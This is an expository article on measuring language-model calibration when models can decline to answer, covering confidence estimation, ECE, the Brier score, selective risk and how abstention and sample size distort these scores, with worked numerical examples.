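# Calibration of language models on the questions they choose to answer

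## Confidence, calibration and the option to decline

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which it gave a 70% chance of rain. Researchers hold language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to the same standard. If a model gives each answer in a batch a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of those answers should be right. Users can then rely on the model's confidence to decide which answers to act on and which to check.

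A language model can also leave a question unanswered. Developers often want it to reply "I don't know" when it is unsure, because a fluent wrong answer may do more harm than no answer. But a model that skips questions is harder to grade, just as a weather service that could skip difficult days would be hard to compare with one that had to forecast every day.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

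Language models have no single measure of confidence. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) list five families of methods for estimating it, which use token probabilities, the model's internal activations, agreement among repeated answers, confidence the model states as a number, and hedging words.

Token probabilities are the most direct. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the product over an answer's tokens is the probability of the whole answer. Long answers come out improbable just because they are long, so evaluators usually take the geometric mean instead. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) writes it as

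$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln \ell_i\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the probability of the i-th of m tokens. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give about 0.76. Strictly, this measures how expected the wording was. A true answer with several common spellings splits its probability among them. A variant known as P(True) gets closer to the real question: the evaluator shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use this score as their baseline.

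The evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ends every multiple-choice question with a request for an answer and a number from 0 to 100. This works even when a company hides its model's token probabilities. If the model hedges with words such as "probably" instead, a second model has to convert the wording into a number. Researchers have checked such conversions against the probabilities that survey respondents attached to 18 phrases like "highly likely". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) argues that 18 phrases are too few for the variety of ordinary conversation. Still, across 80 models on a hard multiple-choice exam, Tao and colleagues found that hedging words gave better calibrated confidence than either stated numbers or token probabilities.

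Self-consistency estimates confidence from agreement across samples, so it needs no access to the model's workings. If a model answers "Lima" in seven of ten replies to the same question, its confidence in "Lima" is 0.7. This takes ten runs instead of one, and a model that repeats the same misconception every time will have a confidence of 1.0 in a wrong answer.

These methods can give very different results, and so can a single method when the prompt changes. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the token probabilities of answers from five open models on four datasets, varying only the text placed before each answer. Average confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether stated or token confidence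 had the lower calibration error. Whether a model counts as well calibrated therefore depends on how its confidence is measured.

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

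so that of 100 answers at 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. Nobody can check this exactly with a finite test, since few answers share precisely the same confidence. The usual approximation sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of those gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

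Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. Zero is the best possible score. The result depends somewhat on how many bins the evaluator picks. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can also cancel out.

The Brier score avoids bins. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for rating forecasts, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In the form now common for language models, it is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

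$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. If the true chance of being right is q and the model states p, the expected penalty is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. A model that guesses blindly among four options and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

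Take ten answers, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the four right answers at 90% add 0.01 each and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, the two right answers add 0.16 each and the three wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives 0.225.

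If the model had instead assigned 60% confidence to all ten answers, its ECE would drop to zero, because six of the ten are right. Its Brier score would worsen to 0.24, because the model would no longer separate answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. This separation, usually called resolution, affects the Brier score but not ECE. In the original example, miscalibration accounts for only 0.025 of the 0.225 Brier score (the average of the squared gaps, 0.01 and 0.04). The other 0.200 comes from the mix of right and wrong answers within each confidence level. Terven and colleagues therefore warn against attributing a lower Brier score to calibration alone.

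### Coverage, selective accuracy and selective risk

Machine-learning researchers were studying classifiers with a "reject option" decades before chatbots existed. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system as a pair: a classifier f that produces an answer, and a selection function g that equals 1 if the system releases the answer and 0 if it says "don't know". Coverage is the share of questions with g = 1. Selective risk is the error rate among those questions only:

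$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{right answers} + \text{wrong answers}}$$

Selective accuracy is one minus selective risk. Suppose the ten answers above came from a twenty-question test, and the model declined the other ten questions. Coverage is 50%, selective accuracy is 60% and selective risk is 40%. The model answered 30% of all the test questions correctly.

The simplest abstention rule is to answer only when confidence reaches a set threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network that classified only the 60% of images it was most confident about had an error rate of about 10% on them. Chatbots often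 have no explicit threshold and decline because of their training or prompt, but their coverage and selective risk can still be measured.

Selective risk means little unless coverage is reported with it. A model that declines every question makes no errors, but its selective risk is undefined because it is zero errors divided by zero answers.

### When no answer comes back

A missing answer can have several causes, and only one of them is uncertainty.

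In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) study what they call epistemic abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has a verifiable answer because its support for its candidate answer is too weak to present it as fact. Here, "abstention" means epistemic abstention unless otherwise specified. Whether abstaining was wise depends on what the model would have answered, which evaluators can probe by requiring a best guess afterwards.

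Refusals on policy grounds don't depend on the model's confidence. A model may know exactly how to do something dangerous and decline to explain it, or know a passage from a novel and decline to quote it for copyright reasons. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, puts these refusals in a separate category and argues that including them in capability scores would confound the scores.

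Some questions have no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with many such questions: false premises, matters of opinion, facts nobody knows, facts that have changed since training, and requests with crucial details missing. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. Declining is the correct response to these questions, and an evaluator can mark it right. When a question does have an answer, "I don't know" is neither right nor wrong in that sense.

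Grading software also cannot read some outputs, such as an essay in place of a letter from A to D, even though the model may have been certain of its answer.

Evaluations often don't separate refusals due to uncertainty from refusals for other reasons. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count any response without a readable A–D choice as a refusal, including policy refusals, disclaimers of uncertainty and free text. Most of their refusals came on questions asking for a specific word from a well-known text, and most of those were about copyright, so the refusal rate is a misleading measure of caution. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention broadly enough to include refusals based on the question, the model's knowledge and human values. That definition suits a survey but is too broad for interpreting a calibration score.

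Evaluators also differ in how they handle refusals and unreadable responses. Tao and colleagues leave out badly formatted responses, and Kim and Kang drop the ones they cannot parse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues enter a random answer at 25% confidence, arguing that exclusion would make models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they are. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, marks refusals and unreadable output as wrong. The same responses could get a different calibration score under each of these rules.

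A model's "I don't know" may be a poor indicator of its uncertainty, even when it looks sincere. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports an abstention figure of 34.5% on true-or-false questions and at most 7.4% on four-option questions under the same manipulation. When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option, accuracy on the affected true-or-false questions ranged from 52.5% to 83.4%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The question format had led the model to decline at least some questions it could answer.

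### Three reasons a score can improve

A calibration score is an average over a set of questions, and a model that can decline to answer affects which questions are in that set. Evaluators commonly compute ECE or the Brier score over answered questions only, so two models given the same test are scored on different questions, as is one model before and after a change to its prompt or training. A difference between the two scores may come from the confidence estimates or from which questions were declined, and evaluators can't tell which from the scores alone.

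A better score can reflect more knowledge, better probabilities, or a different choice of which questions to answer. The score for the ten answers in the earlier example can improve in any of these ways.

| Change | Coverage | Selective accuracy | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| More knowledge: one more of the 60% answers is right | 50% | 70% | 0.05 | 0.205 |
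| Better probabilities: 90% becomes 80%, and 60% becomes 40% | 50% | 60% | 0.00 | 0.200 |
| Different choice: the model declines the five questions at 60% | 25% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.170 |

The last row has the best Brier score in the table, although the model has no new knowledge and its remaining probabilities are unchanged. Declining the five answers at 90% instead would have made both scores worse. In real comparisons the three causes usually occur together, since a new version of a model tends to have more knowledge, express confidence differently and decline different questions.

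Two models that express confidence in the same way can get different calibration scores because one knows more, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. If a model gives every answer the same confidence q and has accuracy a, its ECE is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). Two models that always give 90% confidence, one right 60% of the time and the other 80%, get ECEs of 0.30 and 0.10 and Brier scores of 0.33 and 0.17. In 40 comparisons between pairs of real models, a larger lead in accuracy went with a larger apparent lead in ECE, where lower is better (correlation −0.67).

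One of their remedies is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, so that their accuracy is equal. Many rankings reversed when they controlled for accuracy in this or related ways. The method keeps a median of 78% of the questions, so it also changes the question set, but in the same way for both models. It also requires each model's answer to every question to be marked right or wrong, which is impossible when a model declines to answer.

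## How leaving questions out changes a calibration score

Suppose a model has a best guess and a confidence for every question on a test, even those it declines. Someone who could see them all could compute ECE over the whole test and over only the answered questions. The confidence estimates are the same in both calculations, so any difference comes from the abstention rule. Whether the results differ depends on what information the rule uses and whether the confidence already reflects it.

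### Rules that keep a calibrated model calibrated

Let c be the confidence in an answer. Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let g be 1 if the model answers the question and 0 if it declines. At confidence c, the accuracy of the answered questions differs from the accuracy of all questions by

$$P(Y=1 \mid c,\, g=1) - P(Y=1 \mid c) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y, g \mid c)}{P(g=1 \mid c)}$$

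Among questions with confidence $c$, the accuracy on those the model answers is $E[Yg \mid c] / E[g \mid c]$, which equals $E[Y \mid c] + \mathrm{Cov}(Y, g \mid c) / E[g \mid c]$. Here $Y$ is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is 1 if the model answers the question and 0 if it declines. The covariance is positive if the model is right more often on the questions it answers than it would have been on those it declines. If being right and being answered are unrelated at that confidence, leaving questions out doesn't change the accuracy there.

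If a model's confidence matches its accuracy at every level, meaning that $P(Y=1 \mid c) = c$, the model stays calibrated under any rule for skipping questions that depends only on confidence or chance. Under a confidence threshold, the model answers either every question at a given $c$ or none, so skipping doesn't change its accuracy at the levels where it still answers. Skipping questions by coin flip doesn't change that accuracy either, apart from sampling noise.

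Other rules carry no such assurance. A model may decline because of the topic, the phrasing of the question, or some internal signal that never reaches the number it states. Call this extra information Z. Calibration survives every rule based on c, Z and chance if

$$P(Y=1 \mid c,\, Z) = c$$

If accuracy at confidence c is c for every value of Z, the rule doesn't change it. The rule only decides how many questions to keep from each group with the same value of Z, and any mixture of groups with accuracy c also has accuracy c. The converse also holds. If accuracy differs from c for some values of Z, a rule that answers only where accuracy is above c leaves the model underconfident on everything it answers.

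Staying calibrated after some questions are left out is a much stronger requirement than being calibrated on the full set. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. About 60% of the group do have cancer, but the group could be made up of one half who all have it and another half of whom only 20% do. If a clinic stopped giving risk figures to the first half, it would be telling everyone else in the group that their risk was 60% when it was 20%. The paper also reports hidden variation of this sort in pretrained image and language networks, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

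*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced an intermediate requirement called multicalibration, under which a model must be calibrated on every subset in a chosen collection. A multicalibrated model remains calibrated after abstention if the collection includes the subset of questions it answers. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals. If such a model learns to decline requests for citations, its remaining answers will be underconfident.

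Abstention can also expose poor calibration on a group too small to affect the overall score much. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a medical predictor that is calibrated for the general population but not for the few patients with a certain medical history. If the predictor abstained on everyone else, its calibration score would be its error on those patients alone.

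### Dawid's forecaster

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proves a related theorem about a weather forecaster who states a probability of rain for the next day, sees what happens, and then makes the next forecast. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that every forecast comes from a single probability distribution over everything that might happen, updated on what the forecaster has learned so far. Someone picks a test set of days. They can use any method, as long as they make the decision about each day on the day before and use only information the forecaster already has. Dawid calls such a selection admissible.

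Let $f_k$ be the average forecast over the selected days up to day $k$, and $r_k$ the share of those days on which it rained. Dawid proves that if the number of selected days grows without limit, a coherent forecaster must assign probability 1 to $r_k - f_k$ going to zero. Coherent forecasters therefore expect to be calibrated on every admissible selection.

In the proof, the error on each day is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the error on a selected day has an expected value of zero given what was known the day before. Dividing the error on the n-th selected day by n and adding up the results therefore gives a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value. Its variance never exceeds $\pi^2/24$, because a yes-or-no event has a variance of at most 1/4 and the squares of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on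 add up to $\pi^2/6$. A martingale with bounded variance converges, and Kronecker's lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

The selection must not depend on the outcome. Someone who chose the days after seeing the weather could pick only dry ones and make $r_k$ zero. An evaluator who discards answers after marking them breaks the same condition. When the condition holds, the theorem works because the forecaster's probability already reflects everything the selector may use.

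The theorem describes what forecasters believe, though, and they can be wrong. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane notes that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, proves that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on sequences of weather that are typical in a topological sense. This holds even if we only separate forecasts of at least 50% from lower ones.

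Dawid's forecaster also learns each outcome before making the next forecast, which a model taking a benchmark usually does not. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed the existing theorems and concluded that coherent forecasters always expect to be calibrated when they get this feedback, but only under further conditions when they do not.

Dawid notes that forecasters who adjust their probabilities until the overall calibration curve looks right may still be miscalibrated on other admissible selections. *Calibeating*, a paper on improving forecasts, observes that a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated in a place where it rains every second day. But if it rains on every odd day, the forecast is too low when only those days are counted. Developers often fit a correction to a language model's raw confidence, as Terven and colleagues do with logistic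 regression. At best, a correction based on the confidence score alone makes confidence right on average at each level. Confidence can still be miscalibrated on the questions the model answers if its abstention rule uses any other information.

### How the two subsets add up

ECE over the whole test is never more than the coverage-weighted average of ECE over the answered and declined subsets. To see why, take one confidence bin and add up outcome minus confidence for all the answers in it. The total for the bin is the answered total plus the declined total:

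$$n_b\,(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b) = n_b^A\,(\text{acc}_b^A - \text{conf}_b^A) + n_b^D\,(\text{acc}_b^D - \text{conf}_b^D)$$

Here A marks the answered questions and D the declined ones. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Applying this to every bin, adding the bins together and dividing by the number of questions gives

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{all}} \le \varphi\,\text{ECE}_A + (1-\varphi)\,\text{ECE}_D$$

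where $\varphi$ is coverage. The bins must have the same edges in all three calculations. The two sides are equal if, in every bin, the answered and declined errors point the same way or one of them is zero. If the model is underconfident on the answered questions in a bin and overconfident on the declined ones, the errors partly cancel and the full ECE comes out lower.

Versions of this inequality exist for other ways of grouping answers. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) proves one for a variable it calls proximity, with equality only when there is no cancellation. In *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) define a calibration error that measures the gap within each group of questions. If the groups are "answered" and "declined", this error equals the right-hand side above. In their example, a model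 gives four answers with confidence 0.8. Two belong to a group with accuracy 0.65 and two to a group with accuracy 0.95, so overall calibration is perfect while each group is off by 0.15.

The same argument gives a lower limit. The full ECE cannot be less than the difference between $\varphi\,\text{ECE}_A$ and $(1-\varphi)\,\text{ECE}_D$, whichever is larger.

Compared with ECE on the whole test, if ECE is lower on the answered subset, it must therefore be higher on the declined subset. But if it is higher on the answered subset, it could be higher or lower on the declined subset.

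A standard plot of accuracy against confidence doesn't show this cancellation either. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a less common "grouping diagram" that shows accuracy separately for two groups within each bin. To draw one comparing answered and declined questions, we would need the model's answers to the questions it declined.

### Declining the badly calibrated answers

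A model can reach a perfect ECE by staying silent where its confidence is wrong. Take a test of 1,000 questions. The model gives 600 answers at 0.9 confidence, and 90% of them are right. It gives the other 400 at 0.7, and only 30% of those are right. In total it gets 540 + 120 = 660 questions right, an accuracy of 0.66. The first 600 answers have no calibration gap and the other 400 have a gap of 0.4, so

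$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

If the model now declines every question on which its confidence is below 0.8, it answers the same 600 questions as before, with the same confidence. Its ECE is 0 and its selective accuracy is 0.90. The two sets of answers fall in different bins, so errors do not cancel and the two sides of the inequality are equal.

The confidence threshold changed this model's ECE without changing the gap between confidence and accuracy at any remaining confidence level. A calibrated model therefore stays calibrated when a threshold is applied. A miscalibrated model's ECE rises if the gaps are larger on average among the answers it keeps, and falls if they are larger among those it withholds. If this model had withheld the 600 good answers instead, its ECE would be 0.40.

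Declining the 400 questions may well be what users want, since they see fewer wrong answers and the confidence on the remaining answers is reliable. But the model is no better at estimating its chance of being right. If it had to answer one of the 400, it would still give 70% confidence and have a 30% chance of being right. A second model that answered all 1,000 questions, with 30% confidence on the 400 hard ones, could also have an ECE of 0, and its confidence would be reliable on the whole test.

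Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, construct a similar case with underconfidence. Their model is calibrated on one part of the data, but on the rest the true probability is higher than the stated one by Δ. The calibration error is roughly Δ times the share of miscalibrated cases, and it falls to zero if the system declines exactly those cases. They also prove that for any fixed model and any minimum coverage, some abstention rule gives a calibration error no higher than without abstention. They treat this as an opportunity for developers, who can train a system to find such a rule, but the same effect confounds evaluators' comparisons of confidence estimates.

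Leaving questions out can lower a model's expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model states 0.95 confidence on all 1,000 questions in a test and its accuracy is 0.66. Its ECE is 0.95 − 0.66 = 0.29. If it declines 400 of the harder questions and its accuracy on the rest is 0.90, its ECE drops to 0.05. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE where accuracy is high. Declining hard questions creates this condition by raising accuracy on the questions that remain.

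### Declining within one confidence level

Abstention can also worsen a perfect ECE, whether the model abstains well or badly. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. It is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the other half, so its overall accuracy is 0.7 and its ECE is 0. If it skips either half, its ECE rises to 0.2, because its accuracy on the remaining questions is 0.9 or 0.5 while its confidence is still 0.7.

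A model that states 70% confidence on every question, and is right on 90% of the easier half and 50% of the harder half, has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. If it declines the harder half, its accuracy rises to 90% while its confidence stays at 70%, so ECE rises to 0.2. ECE is also 0.2 if it declines the easier half, because accuracy then falls to 50%. Declining half the questions at random leaves ECE at 0, apart from sampling noise. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would therefore rate the sensible rule of declining harder questions no better than declining easier ones, and worse than declining at random.

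The model's calibration score gets worse as the model gets better at telling hard questions from easy ones. If it declines 80% of the hard questions and 20% of the easy ones, its coverage is still 50%, its accuracy is 0.82, and its ECE is 0.12. If it declined all the hard questions and answered all the easy ones, its accuracy would be 0.9 and its ECE 0.2. ECE rises because the model uses information about difficulty to decide whether to answer, but not to adjust its stated confidence, which stays at 0.7.

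A model that declines the hard half of the questions is underconfident on the ones it answers, while a model that declines the easy half is overconfident. The sign of the calibration error therefore distinguishes the two models, but ECE discards it by taking absolute values. Selective accuracy also distinguishes them, at 0.9 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

Real language models show this pattern. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, estimated the reliability of responses from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using a separate predictor that they had already calibrated topic by topic. Among computer-security responses rated 70–80% likely to be right, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. They then divided these responses according to the model's written reasoning:

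| Responses rated 70–80% | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning considers several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% | 25.6 |
| Other responses | 76.4% | 90.6% | 14.2 |

A system could sensibly withhold responses whenever the reasoning considered several answers, since this would raise accuracy in this confidence range from 74.7% to 90.6%. But it would also make the calibration gap about ten times as large. Calibrating by topic did not prevent this, because the relevant difference was between responses on the same topic.

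### Counting refusals as wrong answers at zero confidence

Some evaluators may prefer to keep declined questions in the calculation, so that a model cannot improve its score by leaving them out. One apparently strict way is to mark each refusal wrong and give it a confidence of 0. For ECE this is generous. An item with confidence 0 and outcome 0 is perfectly calibrated. It adds nothing to the total error in its bin, but it adds one to the number of items, so

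$$\text{ECE}_{\text{with refusals}} = \varphi\,\text{ECE}_A$$

With fixed bin edges this is exact, even if some real answers share the lowest bin with the refusals.

Suppose a model answers 50 questions out of 1,000, all at 90% confidence, and gets 25 right. ECE on its answers is 0.40, which is very poor. If the evaluator includes the 950 refusals and counts each as zero error, ECE falls to 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, which looks excellent. A model that refused every question would score a perfect 0. The Brier score shrinks in the same proportion, from 0.41 to about 0.02. Reporting accuracy over all questions, which is 2.5%, would reveal the poor performance.

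ffrench-Constant and colleagues enter a random answer at 25% confidence for each refusal on a four-option question. This has a similar effect on ECE, because a random answer is right 25% of the time. Each refusal then adds 0.1875 to the Brier total on average instead of nothing, which still improves the average Brier score of any model whose actual answers average worse than 0.1875.

### What happens to the Brier score

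The Brier score responds to abstention in a different way, which is easier to follow once it is split into three parts. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{acc}_b - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

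where a is the overall accuracy of the answers being scored. Reliability is the squared version of calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy varies between confidence levels, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on a. It is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all or none are.

The table applies this first to the model that gives 600 answers at 0.9 and 400 at 0.7, then to the model that gives every answer at 0.7.

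| Case | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **600 at 0.9, 400 at 0.7** | | | | |
| Answers everything | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.224 | 0.202 |
| Declines the 400 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Answers everything, but states 0.3 on the 400 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.224 | 0.138 |
| **Every answer at 0.7** | | | | |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Declines the hard half | 0.040 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.130 |
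| Declines the easy half | 0.040 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.290 |

When the model declines the 400 questions, its Brier score falls by 0.112. Better reliability lowers the score by 0.064. Resolution falls by 0.086, which raises the score, because only one confidence level remains. The largest change is in uncertainty, which falls by 0.134 because the remaining questions are easier for the model. By declining the hard questions, the model gets a score of 0.090, which is better than the 0.138 it would get by correcting its stated confidence on them to 0.3.

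If two weather forecasters cover the same days, it rained equally often for both, so the uncertainty term cancels when one compares their scores. For a language model, the outcome is whether its own answer was right, so the term varies with the model's knowledge, and an abstention rule can change it without changing any answer.

Declining hard questions can also worsen the Brier score, for which lower is better. Suppose that on a very difficult test of 1,000 questions, a model gives 800 answers with a confidence of 0.1, of which 10% are right, and 200 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 60% are right. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.12. If it declines the 800 low-confidence questions, it is still perfectly calibrated and its accuracy rises from 0.2 to 0.6, but its Brier score doubles to 0.24. Answers that are almost certainly wrong get very good Brier scores when the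 model's confidence in them is suitably low, and withholding them removes those scores from the average.

The 0.040 in the last two rows of the table was there all along. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the Brier score into calibration loss, irreducible loss and a "grouping loss", which is the variation in true accuracy among answers with the same confidence. When every answer is at 0.7, half with accuracy 0.9 and half with 0.5, that variance is 0.04. Abstention turns it into visible miscalibration. For squared errors there is an exact equation where ECE has only an inequality:

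$$\varphi\,\text{Rel}_A + (1-\varphi)\,\text{Rel}_D = \text{Rel}_{\text{all}} + V$$

Rel is the reliability term, and V is the average variance in accuracy between answered and declined questions at the same confidence. V is zero if the abstention rule depends only on confidence or chance, and it grows as the rule uses information not reflected in the confidence.

Scoring confidence before any answers are withheld avoids these problems. Terven and colleagues compared several methods of deciding which answers to release, and computed each method's Brier score on the same set of candidate answers instead of on the ones it released. A difference between those scores therefore cannot come from one method releasing answers to easier questions. They could do this because a separate component decided whether to release each answer after the model had produced it. When the model itself replies "I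 don't know", there may be no candidate answer to score.

### Few answers inflate ECE

Abstention also leaves fewer answers to measure, and binned ECE tends to come out too high on small samples. For example, a bin of answers at 0.7 confidence whose true accuracy is exactly 0.7 has no true calibration error, but the accuracy observed in a finite sample will usually be above or below 0.7 by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of the gap, so chance deviations in either direction count as error. With 100 answers in the bin, the gap averages about 0.04. With 10 answers, it averages about 0.11. With a single answer, the gap is 0.3 if the answer is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, which averages 0.42.

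Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration they knew. They gave a perfectly calibrated model confidence scores like those of a real image classifier, drew 200 predictions at a time, and computed ECE with the usual 15 equal-width bins. Across a million repetitions, the estimated error was systematically large, although the true error was zero. A model that answers 20% of a 1,000-question benchmark also gives only 200 answers to score.

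The upward bias in ECE matters most when a model is well calibrated and answers few questions. A perfectly calibrated model has a true ECE of zero, so the measured value can only be too high. For a badly calibrated model, chance moves the measured gap both up and down, and much of this averages out. ECE is also biased downwards, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel. Roelofs and colleagues found that ECE measured on a finite sample can be too high or too low overall.

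Results from a language model fit this account. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured the ECE of DeepSeek-8B on random subsets of WinoBias, a dataset for studying gender bias, with 100 subsets of each size.

| Answers in subset | Mean ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

When the number of answers falls from 500 to 50, the mean score rises by only 0.023, as expected for a model this poorly calibrated. The spread of scores grows about fivefold, but part of that increase is an artefact. The dataset has only 771 items, so subsets of 500 overlap heavily and are bound to have similar scores.

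Small samples also make real miscalibration hard to detect. In another simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, a test on fewer than 500 answers could reliably detect a calibration error only if it exceeded 10%. Detecting an error of 2% required more than 10,000 answers. Many benchmarks have fewer questions than that, and the sample shrinks further when a model declines to answer some of them.

Better estimators reduce the bias. Bins that each hold the same number of answers work better than bins of equal width, because a model's confidence scores often crowd near the top of the scale. Roelofs and colleagues also recommend either subtracting an estimate of the bias or using ECE-sweep, which uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Subtraction did better for perfectly calibrated models, and ECE-sweep did better for miscalibrated ones. *Human-Alignment,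 Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its calibration measurements. Fisch and colleagues plot calibration error against coverage, starting at 5% coverage so that enough predictions remain.

The upward bias of ECE in small samples raises the scores of cautious models, which answer fewer questions. Declining to give badly calibrated answers lowers their scores, and a reported ECE may contain both effects. An evaluator can estimate the effect of sample size by comparing models on equal numbers of answers. If one model answers 1,000 questions and another answers 200, the evaluator can draw many random sets of 200 from the first model's answers and average their ECE. Random omission does not alter true calibration, so any rise above the first model's original score is due to sample size alone. The Brier score needs no such correction,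 because it is a simple average over the answers and a small sample makes it noisier without biasing it. However, its estimated reliability term has the same upward bias as ECE.

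## Guarantees about the answered questions

Users act on the answers a model gives them. If a system tells a doctor that a patient has a 70% risk of cancer, the doctor can rely on that figure only if about 70% of the patients who receive it develop cancer. The estimates the system withheld for other patients do not affect this. On this view, users benefit when a model's calibration score improves because the model declines questions on which its confidence is wrong.

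This is the best argument for scoring only the answered questions, and researchers have based several methods on it. Some aim to make confidence match accuracy among the answers a system releases. Others limit the share of released answers that are wrong, often with proofs.

### Selective calibration

Most abstention rules try to raise accuracy by declining cases the model will probably get wrong. Fisch and colleagues argue that this can be the wrong aim. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but a doctor who knew about the 30% might choose a different care plan. They want a system to release the 30% if it is reliable, and to abstain when its confidence can't be trusted. They call the goal selective calibration:

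$$E[\,Y \mid f(X)=p,\; g(X)=1\,] = p$$

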